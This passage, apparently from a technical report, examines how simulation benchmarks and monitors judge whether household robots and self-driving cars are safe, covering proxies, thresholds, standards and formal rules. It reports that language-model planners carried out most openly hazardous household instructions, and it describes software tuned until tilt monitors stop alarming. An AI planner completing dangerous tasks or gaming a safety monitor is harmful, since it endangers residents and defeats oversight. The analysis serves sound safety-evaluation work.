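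Household simulators add object states to the physics. These are labels such as "open", "switched on", "dirty" or "broken", which the simulator changes by rule. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms whose objects have such labels. A program can check a label in one line of code, but only if the simulator's designers included it. AI2-THOR has no "wet" state, so a program cannot check whether water reached the carpet. Yin and colleagues had to imitate pouring by turning the held object upside down.

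Other simulators go further in modelling liquids and heat. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses OmniGibson, which represents a liquid as particles that can fill, soak or cover an object. In principle, a monitor could count the particles that land outside the cup. Objects in OmniGibson can also heat up, cool down, freeze and thaw.

Even so, simulators of this kind can't show whether a hot particle on a forearm causes a burn. They don't model skin or bone, so engineers use contact between the robot and a person as a proxy for injury. This works for blows, cuts and crushing, because the robot or something it holds has to touch the person first, but not for a scald from spilled tea, smoke from a burning pan or a fall on a wet floor. Often the simulation doesn't include a person at all. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs includes only changes that the robot itself causes, and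 leaves out what the people in the home are doing.

Engineers usually use how close the robot comes to a person and how fast it approaches as proxies for fear. But two residents may react differently to the same approach, and one may be afraid of the robot even when it is standing still across the room. Only people can tell an engineer whether these proxies are accurate. Birchler and colleagues report that safety metrics and perceived safety don't always agree, which suggests that the engineer should ask them.

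### How household benchmarks decide what is unsafe

Several research groups have built benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, to test whether household robots act safely. Most test a planner, a language model that receives an instruction and chooses actions such as "pick up the cup" from a menu. The simulator then carries out those actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for robots still mostly use household simulators. Three of these benchmarks show how much unsafe behavior researchers have managed to define in a form that can be checked automatically.

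Yin and colleagues gave nine planning agents 750 tasks, 450 hazardous and 300 safe for comparison. They distinguish ten hazards, five to people (fire, electric shock, explosion, poisoning and slipping) and five to property, including liquid damage and breakage. Most of the hazardous instructions are openly dangerous, such as putting a fork into a toaster that is on, and a good agent refuses or fails to carry them out. The main measure is therefore the risk rate, the share of hazardous tasks that the agent completes.

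Two evaluators decide whether the agent completed the task. One compares the objects' states after the run with a written condition. For "Break the vase", the condition is that an object of type "Vase" has the label "isBroken". The other uses GPT-4 to judge from the instruction and the agent's plan whether the plan would probably accomplish the task. Yin and colleagues added it because AI2-THOR lacks states such as "wet", and because its unstable physics can make a sound plan fail. GPT-4 receives only the instruction and the plan, so its judgment doesn't take into account what happened in the run.

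With GPT-4 as the underlying model, most of the nine agents refused none of the hazardous tasks that had explicit step-by-step goals, and even the most cautious refused only 10%. The measured completion rate for these tasks depends on the evaluator. An agent called MLDT completed 54% when judged by object states and 69% when judged by GPT-4. For another agent, Lota-Bench, the rates were 60% and 38% respectively, so neither evaluator is consistently stricter.

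This benchmark also uses steps as a proxy for time in its longer tasks, because the instructions for writing them state that there is no concept of time. A typical safety requirement is that the robot turns off the stove burner within two steps of turning it on. A step might represent a second or ten minutes, so a robot could meet this requirement and still leave the burner on long enough for a pan to boil dry.

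SafeAgentBench would record the tea run as a success because "Bring me a cup of tea" is a harmless instruction and the cup ends up on the side table. The plan is the same whether or not the arm brakes sharply beside the chair, so GPT-4 would not flag a problem either. The benchmark lists liquid damage as a hazard, but it can't check for the wet surface.

IS-Bench is closer to the tea example because its instructions are harmless and the danger arises while the robot carries them out. It has 161 scenarios with 388 risks in ten categories, such as fire, falling objects and food contamination. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o draft safety principles for a collection of household scenes, then removed the risks that were extremely rare or difficult to simulate, which left 30 principles. A harm that OmniGibson can't easily show is therefore left off the list, so nobody notices later that it has no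 monitor.

Each risk in IS-Bench has a condition and a trigger. For the stove, the condition is "(not toggled ?stove)" and the trigger is switching it on. About a quarter of the conditions are pre-cautions, which must hold before a risky action, and the rest are post-cautions, which the robot must satisfy afterwards. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the plate ends up clean, but the robot fails the pre-caution because it wiped the plate too late. *EMBGuard* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes a second kind of check that applies only to the final state. A robot can pass that check even if it leaves a stove burning unattended throughout the run, as long as it turns the stove off at the end.

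Lu and colleagues call a task safely completed if the robot reaches the goal and meets every triggered condition. They also report a safety recall,

SRec = (conditions triggered and met) / (conditions triggered).

With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 42.5% completed safely, and reached 52.5% when the prompt made it identify the hazards first. GPT-4o rose to 67.5% when it was given the exact conditions in advance. Both models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to current planners, but the same checks would apply to newer ones.

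Those checks leave out nine of the 30 principles. No program tests during the run whether the robot dries a wet floor, wipes a spill off a wooden countertop, overfills a container that it is heating, keeps sharp objects away from people or uses too much force on glass. For these, Lu and colleagues only ask the model before the run which hazards it expects, and GPT-4 compares the answer with the principles. Their explanation that such principles are hard to express symbolically is plausible for a rule like "close the door gently". It is less obvious for the countertop, since OmniGibson can represent a surface covered with liquid. The simulator may well hold the data needed for that principle and lack only a program to check it.

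For the tea run, IS-Bench has the right check for the hob, although the robot would pass without being tested if the scenario started with the hob already on. IS-Bench wouldn't record the scald, because the planner chooses "place on top" but not how sharply the arm brakes, and the simulation doesn't include the person in the armchair. The robot might still violate one principle, which requires it to let a hot liquid cool before putting its container on a wooden or plastic surface. The principle's listed trigger is putting something hot on a countertop, but if a scenario applied it to a wooden side table, the robot would fail for endangering the table, rather than the person, whenever it served the tea hot.

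The third benchmark, *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has 1,312 tasks in four settings: websites, phones, household planning and control of a robot arm. The planning part builds on IS-Bench and OmniGibson. In the arm part, a model turns camera images directly into motion commands in the LIBERO simulator. Most of the nine published risk categories are digital, such as privacy leakage and data loss, and only one is physical harm, although Li and colleagues say they categorise risks separately for robots.

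Their safety rate is the share of trajectories, meaning recorded runs, that trigger no predefined risk. For N runs,

safety rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[run i triggers no predefined risk],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Rules check the risks where they can, and GPT-5 judges the recorded actions and states where they can't. Only risks that an executed action turns into an observable change in the environment count. If an agent shows a risky intention but nothing changes as a result, the run stays safe. Yin and colleagues' plan reader works the other way round, because it can mark a dangerous plan as accomplished even if the simulated robot never managed to carry it out.

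Li and colleagues have good reason for their restriction, since a plan that fails injures nobody and intentions are hard to read. But a change is observable only if it appears in the simulator's record, so any harm the simulator doesn't represent counts as safe by definition. The safety rate also rises when more plans fail, as these results show (all figures are percentages of runs).

| Agent | Setting | Task completed | Safety rate | Completed and safe | Failed and safe |
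|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Household planning | 65.8 | 30.4 | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 | Household planning | 55.3 | 36.0 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Robot arm | 56.9 | 53.0 | 35.2 | 17.8 |
| π0.5 | Robot arm | 23.9 | 52.2 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | Phone | 25.6 | 79.2 | 19.2 | 60.0 |

The best agent completed 35.2% of its tasks safely. In the phone setting, Li and colleagues call the safety rates artificially inflated, because agents that struggle with the task rarely reach the risky step. The same may be true of π0.5, which had no extra training on the arm tasks. Its safety rate is almost equal to OpenVLA-OFT's, but it failed the task in nearly three-quarters of its safe runs. Lu and colleagues' safety recall avoids this problem by counting only triggered conditions, though there can be very few of them. Even when told every condition in advance, Qwen2.5-VL-32B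 completed under 2% of the tasks, yet it scored 100% on pre-cautions.

In the arm setting of BeSafe-Bench, the robot could brake too sharply beside the chair. But the actions listed for that setting are picking up, placing, stacking, opening, closing and switching things on and off, and none of these involves a liquid. The cup would arrive upright with no observable change to indicate a spill, so the run would count as safe in the safety rate.

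### When the simulator generates video

Since 2025, robotics groups have also tested robots in a different kind of simulator, a video generator that has learned from recordings what usually happens next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind adapted from its Veo 2 model. The model receives images from the robot's cameras and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates the frames that the cameras would record if the robot moved that way. The robot's control model, called its policy, uses these frames to choose the next movements.

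A simulator that generates video produces only pixels, so a program can't query a cup's position, whether the gripper is touching it or whether the hob is on. Somebody has to look at the frames and judge. In DeepMind's study, people watched eight-second clips and marked each one as a success or a failure.

A video model can show things that physics simulators handle badly. The Gemini Robotics Team gives soft objects, liquids and people as examples. The team created dangerous situations by editing hazards into camera images, then let the policy act in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. A video model might also show tea running down the side of the cup, which AI2-THOR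 can't produce.

The team also compared the generated clips with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The generated clips ranked the policies well, although they predicted lower success rates than the robots really achieved. One of its measures is the mean maximum rank violation. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, out of n policies,

MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator ranks i and j in the wrong order].

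The ranking error is zero if the simulator puts every pair in the right order. It was 0.06 in a comparison of how four kinds of scene change, such as a new background or an unfamiliar object, affected one policy.

That is useful for choosing between policies, but an oracle has to judge single runs. A simulator can rank eight policies perfectly and still show the tea staying in the cup in a run where it would have spilled. In the safety tests, the team reproduced dangers that the video had shown, which tests whether the simulator's alarms were right, but didn't report how many real dangers the video failed to show. The team does say that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and includes a clip in which an object appears out of nowhere. Eight seconds would also be too short for the hob case, and a robot parked in the hallway would have to be in view of a camera.

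*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, says a generated clip must be judged separately on whether the robot succeeded and on whether the video is faithful to what would have happened. The survey calls a clip outcome-preserving if it ends in the same success or failure as the real run would have. When a clip wrongly shows success, the policy looks better than it is.

Newer systems mostly use a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to judge the videos. The reliability of these judges is a separate problem; *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that one matched human scores on about 88% of more than 5,000 videos, while *RoboWorld* (2026) shows another marking scenes that had barely changed as successes. But even a perfectly reliable judge assesses only what its prompt specifies. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), GPT-4o receives every third frame and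 decides whether the robot completed the instruction. The judge in *WorldArena* (2026) compares the final frames with those of a reference run, and its prompt allows for rendering errors such as deformed objects. This is reasonable when the video model has drawn a cup badly, but it could also lead the judge to overlook a cup that the gripper has crushed.

*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) has the most careful prompt of these. It lists three faults of generated video for the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to watch for: objects that move without being touched by the gripper, objects that keep moving after the gripper releases them, and sudden jumps to the finished state. The judge must identify what caused the outcome before deciding whether the task succeeded, and it gives separate scores for cause, success, contact and physical realism. A physics simulator would provide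 the contact data directly. None of the four scores measures harm, so a cup that reaches the table with liquid spilled around it could also pass here.

### When a proxy is good enough

An engineer may argue that a simulator needs only enough detail to compute a good proxy for an injury such as a burn, and doesn't need to simulate the injury itself. A smoke detector doesn't measure injury either, and people rely on it because smoke usually comes before the injury. On this view, more detail would slow down every run for no benefit.

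The reply is right when the harm can't happen unless the proxy moves first. Write m(w) for the highest value that the proxy reaches in run w before any harm occurs, and θ for the threshold. The proxy rules out false passes for that harm if

harm in w ⇒ m(w) ≥ θ

for every run w that the scenario could produce. The reverse isn't necessary, because a proxy that crosses the threshold without any harm only causes a false alarm. Distance is a good proxy for being hit, since the robot has to come close before it can strike anybody. "Hob on with nobody in the kitchen" is a good proxy for a pan that boils dry unattended.

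When a simulator does not model a harm, the proxy for that harm has to be one of its causes, because the simulator leaves out its effects too. In a real home, a scald from hot tea has effects that would be easy to measure, such as a wet sleeve, a cry, or an arm pulled back. None of these occurs in a simulator without tea.

A proxy fails when the harm has another cause. The tea example used the cup's tilt as a proxy for a spill, with an alarm above 20 degrees. But tea also spills from a level cup. If a cup slows down at a rate a, the surface of the liquid settles at an angle φ to the horizontal, with

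tan φ = a/g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose that the arm carries the cup at 0.7 metres per second and stops within 0.2 seconds. Then a = 3.5 metres per second squared and φ is about 20 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the tea climbs 4 × tan φ ≈ 1.4 centimetres up one side, and a sudden jolt makes it slosh higher than that. The tilt monitor would read zero throughout.

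The engineer could repair this proxy without simulating any liquid. The simulator already computes the cup's acceleration, so the monitor can combine it with the tilt to calculate the angle the tea's surface would make with the cup. The team could then fill a real cup with coloured water, repeat the simulated motions with the real arm and record when the water spills. The team would learn more about the proxy from a few dozen such trials than from thousands of simulated runs, because the simulated runs contain no liquid. Nobody can run the equivalent trial for a crushed hand, and the team would have to ask people who live with the robot whether it frightens them.

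Tuning can also make a proxy unreliable, even if it worked well at first. Developers change the control software until the monitors stop raising alarms. If the monitor measures only tilt, a robot can pass by holding the cup level while braking as hard as before. Tilt may have been correlated with spills under the old software, when the arm both tilted the cup and braked hard, but not under the new version.

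Even the repaired proxy leaves out how full the cup is. The stop in the example would probably be harmless if the tea were 3 centimetres below the rim, but the tea would spill if it were only half a centimetre below.

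## Where the threshold is set

Once a monitor has a quantity to measure, someone has to choose the value at which a run fails. The third premise behind a pass is that this threshold separates harmful from harmless behaviour. Harmful runs pass if the threshold is too lenient, and if it is too strict, harmless runs fail and engineers learn to ignore the alarms. Some measures can't separate the two at any value because they leave out a factor that determines whether a person is injured or only frightened.

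### Distance, time and force

Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the robot and a person or object at any moment of the run. A simulator can compute it exactly, but the measure ignores speed, so a robot that passes 30 centimetres from somebody's feet gets the same score whether it is moving slowly or fast. The result also depends on whether the program measures from the robot's centre or its surface.

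Time to collision (TTC) brings in speed. It is the gap g divided by the closing speed c,

TTC = g / c,

which is the time left until contact if neither party changes speed or direction. Monitors usually compare its lowest value in a run with the threshold. A home robot 0.9 metres from a person and closing at 0.6 metres per second has a TTC of 1.5 seconds. So does a car 30 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 20 metres per second, although the car would probably kill and the robot would probably bruise. TTC also gives no warning of tailgating. Two cars a metre apart at the same motorway speed have a closing speed of zero, so their TTC is infinite until the front one brakes.

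Stopping distance is the distance that the robot still covers after it should have started to stop. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking deceleration b,

d = v·t + v²/(2b).

At 0.8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration b of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is d = 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 metres. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the robot has less free space ahead of it than d. This catches danger before anything comes close, but it depends on the assumed value of b. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 0.56 metres. The formula also leaves out what the other party does and any harm that the braking itself causes, such as the tea spilled when the arm stopped sharply beside the armchair.

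Contact force is more directly related to injury than the other three measures, but it is zero in every near miss. A single peak value also omits the contact area, the duration and the part of the body hit.

### Five runs and three thresholds

Suppose a home robot drives towards a resident in a hallway in five simulated runs, and the lowest time to collision in each run is 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds respectively. One run fails with a threshold of 1.0 seconds, three fail with 1.5 seconds, and four fail with 2.0 seconds. The team could therefore report a failure rate of 20%, 60% or 80% for the same software, depending on the threshold.

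The team can't say which threshold is best without knowing which runs were harmful, and its simulator doesn't model people losing their balance. Suppose the resident would in reality have stepped back and fallen in the runs at 0.7 and 1.3 seconds. She was using a walking frame in the run at 1.3 seconds.

| Threshold | Runs that fail | False alarms | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
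| 1.5 s | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 4 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold classifies all five runs correctly, because the harmful run at 1.3 seconds had more time to spare than the harmless one at 1.1. Raising the threshold removes the false pass but adds false alarms. If a false pass is worse than a false alarm, as it normally is in safety work, 1.5 seconds is the best of the three. But the team can't see the last two columns, so it has to guess which runs are harmful.

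Knowing more about the person would help more than a better guess at a single threshold. If the monitor used a threshold of 1.0 seconds for people who are steady on their feet and 1.5 seconds for people with a walking frame, all five verdicts would be right.

The team can also fool itself by choosing the threshold after looking at the results. If a release is due and four in five runs have failed at a threshold of 2.0 seconds, someone will argue for 1.0. Writing the threshold down before the tests, with a reason that doesn't depend on their results, makes this harder. The reason usually comes from data on injury or pain, the physics of braking, or a comparison with a human driver.

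### Pain limits for robots that touch people

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2016, sets contact limits for industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. According to a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019), it divides the body into 29 locations and allows contact up to the onset of pain. It limits force for blunt contacts and pressure for semi-sharp ones, because the same force hurts more through a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 20 square centimetres, but 100 newtons per square centimetre through a tool edge of 1 square centimetre.

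The limits also depend on whether the person can get away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that the robot clamps a body part in a quasi-static contact but only pushes it aside in a transient one. ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons on a clamped hand and 280 newtons in a brief blow. These limits are little use if the simulator gets the force wrong. For example, the forearm blow calculated earlier would fail with a simulation time step of 1 millisecond and pass with a time step of 10 milliseconds.

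In ISO/TS 15066, the pressure limits for clamping with a semi-sharp object are based on measurements, while the limits for blunt contacts and for impacts came from older literature. This difference helps reconcile two conflicting accounts of the limits. DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a project page of the German Social Accident Insurance, describes measurements of people's pain thresholds under slowly increasing pressure, which went into ISO/TS 15066. But a later Fraunhofer IFF report says that the existing limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people.

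Fraunhofer IFF tested more than 100 people to replace the weaker values. It used a pendulum for impacts and an algometer, which presses a probe against the body with increasing force, for clamping. Participants end the algometer test when they feel slight pain. The values differ from person to person, so somebody still has to decide whose value becomes the limit. If the limit is set at the median pain threshold, a contact that just meets it would hurt half of the people it touched. A limit that protects nearly everybody has to be lower, so the robot has to be slower or lighter.

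The onset of pain is a cautious limit for healthy adults, who generally feel pain well before a blunt contact injures them. If the test is meant to detect injury, this limit will therefore produce many false alarms and few false passes. The margin between pain and injury may disappear for a resident with fragile skin, or for one whose diabetes has dulled the feeling in her feet.

ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. The annex on separation distances, for robots that slow down or stop as people approach, is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow it. The standard applies to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products, service robots and any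 site the public can enter. The makers of the tea robot could still use the hand limit, which may be the best figure they can find, but they would be applying a limit for factory workers to an 85-year-old.

### A distance from the physics of braking

For vehicles, engineers can calculate how much room a driver needs instead of choosing a fixed distance. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For one car following another, the safe gap is

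d_safe = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)).

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car takes a reaction time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance if it slows at b_min, the least braking it is guaranteed to apply. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

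Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 4.5, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 10 + 0.6 + 61.9 − 25 ≈ 47 metres.

Under RSS, a car fails if it responds wrongly to a gap that is too short. The short gap alone isn't a failure, since another driver may have cut in. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) turns this into a monitor for simulated motorway driving. Once the car is too close to another both lengthways and sideways, it must limit its acceleration for the first half-second, then brake or steer away as the rules require until it is safe again.

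Each of 1,000 random ten-second scenarios, involving the car under test and two others, was judged by two rules. In total, 594 runs failed a simple rule with fixed distances, and 229 failed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Of these, 210 failed both rules, 384 failed only the fixed-distance rule, and 19 failed only RSS. The remaining 387 passed both. The choice of rule therefore changed the verdict in 403 runs, although the driving was identical.

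Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the 384 runs meaningless and the 19 meaningful, but they had no independent judgement of which runs were dangerous, so these labels assume that RSS is right. Their published parameter table gives the maximum braking as 2.5 metres per second squared and the minimum required braking as 4, the reverse of what a cautious user of the formula would assume. With these values, two cars at 20 metres per second would need no gap. If the two values are swapped in the table, the gap is about 60 metres. If the experiment used the values as printed, a more cautious setting could have failed many more runs.

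An RSS pass also doesn't mean that no harm occurred. In one of the study's examples, another car turns in front of the car under test and hits it. If the car under test responds as the rules require, the run passes despite the collision. That verdict makes sense for assigning responsibility and finding software faults, but it is a false pass by the definition of harm used here.

Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) make the opposite complaint, that rules of this kind are too strict. Their report for the British driverless-car company Five AI, *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, also proposes a public test oracle. They take the example of a child playing near parked cars and calculate that the blame-free behaviour in what was then the latest paper on formal driving models would require driving at 10 to 15 miles per hour, whereas people "can and do drive safely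 at 20-25mph in the same scenarios". In their view, such models miss the social norms and local customs that human drivers use.

The disagreement is partly about what "safely" means. A driver who passes parked cars at 25 miles per hour usually hurts nobody, because children seldom run out, but may be unable to stop when one does. If the driver reacts in 1 second and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres to stop from 15 miles per hour and about 20 metres from 25.

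Waymo reported that its car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child in Santa Monica. Those figures support the stricter limit in at least one real case. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, so it would have stopped a car that started below √(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 miles per hour, including one traveling at 15, before it reached her.

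Still, 15 miles per hour is not the right threshold for every street with parked cars. An oracle that failed every faster run would fail most ordinary driving, and Koopman and colleagues are right that a car can't follow such a rule and also fit in with traffic. A team could reserve the limit for places and times where children are likely, such as a street beside a school at drop-off time.

### A comparison with a careful driver

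Regulators can base the threshold on what a good driver would have managed instead of choosing a distance. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. In the model, the driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers can simulate the same cut-in with this model, and if the modelled driver avoids the collision, the automated system should too.

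The regulation also has a direct formula for cut-ins. If the other car is slower and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v_rel/(2·6) + 0.35,

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second and the TTC is in seconds. The first term follows from braking at 6 metres per second squared. A car that closes at v_rel needs v_rel²/(2·6) metres to remove that speed difference, and dividing this distance by v_rel turns it into a time. The other 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before full braking. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the limit is 0.77 seconds. At 10 it is 1.18 seconds and at 20 it is 2.02, so the limit moves through the whole range of thresholds in the hallway example as the speed rises. A single fixed TTC would be too strict for slow traffic or too lenient for fast traffic.

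This limit determines which collisions the system should have been able to avoid, whereas the one in the hallway fails a run when the time to collision (TTC) is too low. If the TTC was below this limit, a run can meet the requirement even though the collision injures somebody.

Another weakness of the model driver as a standard of care is that it reacts only after the other car has started to move over. A careful person may see a lorry ahead of that car, guess that the car's driver will want to overtake, and ease off before the car moves. A system can match the model in every cut-in and still be worse than such a person at avoiding the situation. Waymo's comparison with a human driver in Santa Monica had the same limitation.

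A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed under the regulation from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour, and the UN's vehicle forum has since worked on rules for automated driving well beyond motorway lanes. The method is harder to apply to home robots. Lane keeping is a fairly narrow task that millions of people perform, so researchers can measure how quickly they react. It is less clear whether the reference for a one-armed robot carrying a hot cup would be a waiter, a nurse or the resident's daughter.

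### A lane limit and people's judgements

Researchers who test self-driving software in simulation often use a much simpler limit. A run fails if the car leaves its lane, which they call going out of bounds. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared this criterion with the judgements of 50 people.

Each participant watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on a screen, then through a virtual-reality headset from outside the car, and then from the driver's seat. In each setting they had a warm-up drive, a drive on a clear road and one with obstacles, and they rated the safety of the last two from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In CARLA they also took some drives in which they could control the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered.

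On average, people rated runs that passed the criterion as safer than runs that failed it (p = 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁴). In a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing run, the passing run has the higher safety rating about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure would be 50% if the criterion were unrelated to people's judgements and 100% if it separated the ratings perfectly.

Obstacles made failing runs seem considerably less safe, but had no statistically significant effect on the ratings of passing runs (p = 0.06). The lane criterion does not distinguish between a car drifting onto empty grass and one drifting into a post. One participant called a drive without obstacles unsafe, but not very unsafe, because the grass posed no threat.

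The evidence is limited because 37 of the 50 participants worked or studied in computer science. Each person also gave many ratings, but the statistical test treats ratings as independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The ratings cannot serve as the correct answers either, because people felt safer when they could control the speed (p = 0.013), even though some of those drives ended in a crash.

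Birchler and colleagues also show two runs that pass the criterion but few people would call safe. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and heads towards solid posts at 50 kilometres per hour. In the other, it drives through a red light. A stricter lane limit would catch neither, because both cars stay in their lanes. Catching them requires monitors for speed and traffic signals, so these false passes result from missing checks rather than the threshold.

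### A near miss on the test track

Even a sensible threshold can fail when the simulated value differs from the real one. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with a real car on a closed track in California and a detailed simulation of the same track. The car, running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then continued. On the track, the pedestrian was a dummy on a moving platform.

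A run failed if the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian fell to 2.5 metres or less. The team chose this value because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre. Its software also recorded the margin by which each run passed or failed. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% failed. The team ran seven cases on the track, two that had failed in simulation and five that had passed, for a total of 23 runs.

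The simulation was a useful guide to which cases would break the limit on the track. The two cases that failed in simulation broke it in five of their eight track runs, and one of those runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The five cases that passed in simulation stayed within the limit in 14 of 15 track runs. The exception was one of the three runs of case M3, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with a minimum of 5.85 metres in simulation. Fremont and colleagues call this a very near miss.

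Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved this. M3 would fail in simulation only if the limit were above 5.85 metres, and six of the seven chosen cases would then fail. Adding a margin for simulator error to the real limit of 2.5 metres wouldn't have worked either. The simulated distance in M3 was 3.91 metres too long, and a limit of 6.41 metres would fail all seven cases, including the two that the team had chosen as robustly safe.

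Most of the problem therefore comes from differences between the simulation and the track. Fremont and colleagues list possible causes, including a different starting position, inaccurate physics, unrealistic sensor data and different computer timing. They also replayed four other track runs in the simulator, using the pedestrian's actual timing, and found maximum deviations of roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Identical simulations also differed from each other, but by less.

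Poor fidelity may be only part of the explanation. The other two track runs of M3 had minimum distances of 6.36 and 5.73 metres, close to the simulated value. The team attributed the near miss to planning, because Apollo switched between a plan to yield to the pedestrian and a plan to go first. If a small difference in timing can change that decision, a single simulated run may end safely even in an accurate simulator. Repeating the simulation many times would make a near miss more likely to appear.

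The collision in the same experiment does show a threshold problem, because no limit on centre-to-centre distance could fail that run and pass all the runs without a collision. The car inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and hit the dummy at a centre-to-centre distance of 2.06 metres. Two other runs had smaller minimum distances, 1.58 and 1.94 metres, without a collision, because a pedestrian beside a car can be nearer to its centre than one touching the front bumper.

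Time to collision did worse. A threshold of 1.5 seconds would have failed six of the 23 track runs and passed the only one with a collision. The lowest value in that run was 2.10 seconds, partly because the car was moving slowly and partly because the team divided the distance from the car's centre by the speed, so the result doesn't reach zero on contact. Measuring from the surface of the car, as Fremont and colleagues planned to do next, would remove this error without changing the threshold.

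## How automated checks are written and how they go wrong

A monitor with a sensible limit can still give the wrong verdict if the program that implements the limit contains a mistake. Even a correct program proves nothing about the robot if the situation it checks never comes up in the run. The fourth premise excludes both problems by requiring that the check is correct and that the run exercised it.

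### A rule in signal temporal logic

Engineers often write safety rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured values change over time. A formula combines simple comparisons, such as "speed is at most 0.25 metres per second", using "and", "or", "not" and time operators. The operator "always" means at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" means at some moment in it.

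Suppose a home robot has to obey this rule: always, if a person is within 1 metre, speed is at most 0.25 metres per second. With d for the distance to the nearest person and v for the robot's speed, the formula is

G (d ≤ 1 → v ≤ 0.25),

where G stands for "always" (globally) and the arrow for "if … then". An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. At any given moment, the robot therefore complies if nobody is within 1 metre or if it is moving slowly enough.

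STL also gives each run a margin, which researchers call its robustness. It measures how far the run was from breaking the rule. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) describes the starting point, which is to express each comparison as a function that is zero or more when the comparison holds. For the speed limit this function is 0.25 − v, and for keeping away from people it is d − 1. "Or" takes the larger of the two, and "always" takes the lowest value over time, so the margin is

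ρ = minₜ max(d(t) − 1, 0.25 − v(t)).

A positive margin means the robot obeyed the rule, and a negative margin means it broke it. Suppose the rule requires a robot to stay more than 1 metre from a person or move slower than 0.25 metres per second. For each reading, the check takes the larger of two values: the distance minus 1, and 0.25 minus the speed. The margin is the smallest result from the run. When the robot is 3 metres away and moving at 0.8 metres per second, the result is 2. At 1.2 metres and 0.5 metres per second it is 0.2, and at 0.8 metres and 0.2 metres per second it is 0.05. If these are the only three readings, the margin is 0.05 and the run narrowly passes. If the robot had been moving at 0.4 metres per second in the last reading, the margin would have been −0.15 and the run would have failed.

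The formula compares metres with metres per second, which makes the size of the margin somewhat arbitrary. Measuring the distance in centimetres would multiply only the distance term by 100. This wouldn't change the sign of the margin, so the verdict would stay the same, but it might change the ranking of runs. Engineers can divide each term by a scale, for instance 1 metre for the distance and 0.25 metres per second for the speed. Choosing the scales means deciding how much extra distance makes up for how much extra speed.

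*Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) explains that the margin lets an algorithm search automatically for runs that break a rule. The algorithm can vary the starting positions, keep the variations that lower the margin, and continue until the margin falls below zero.

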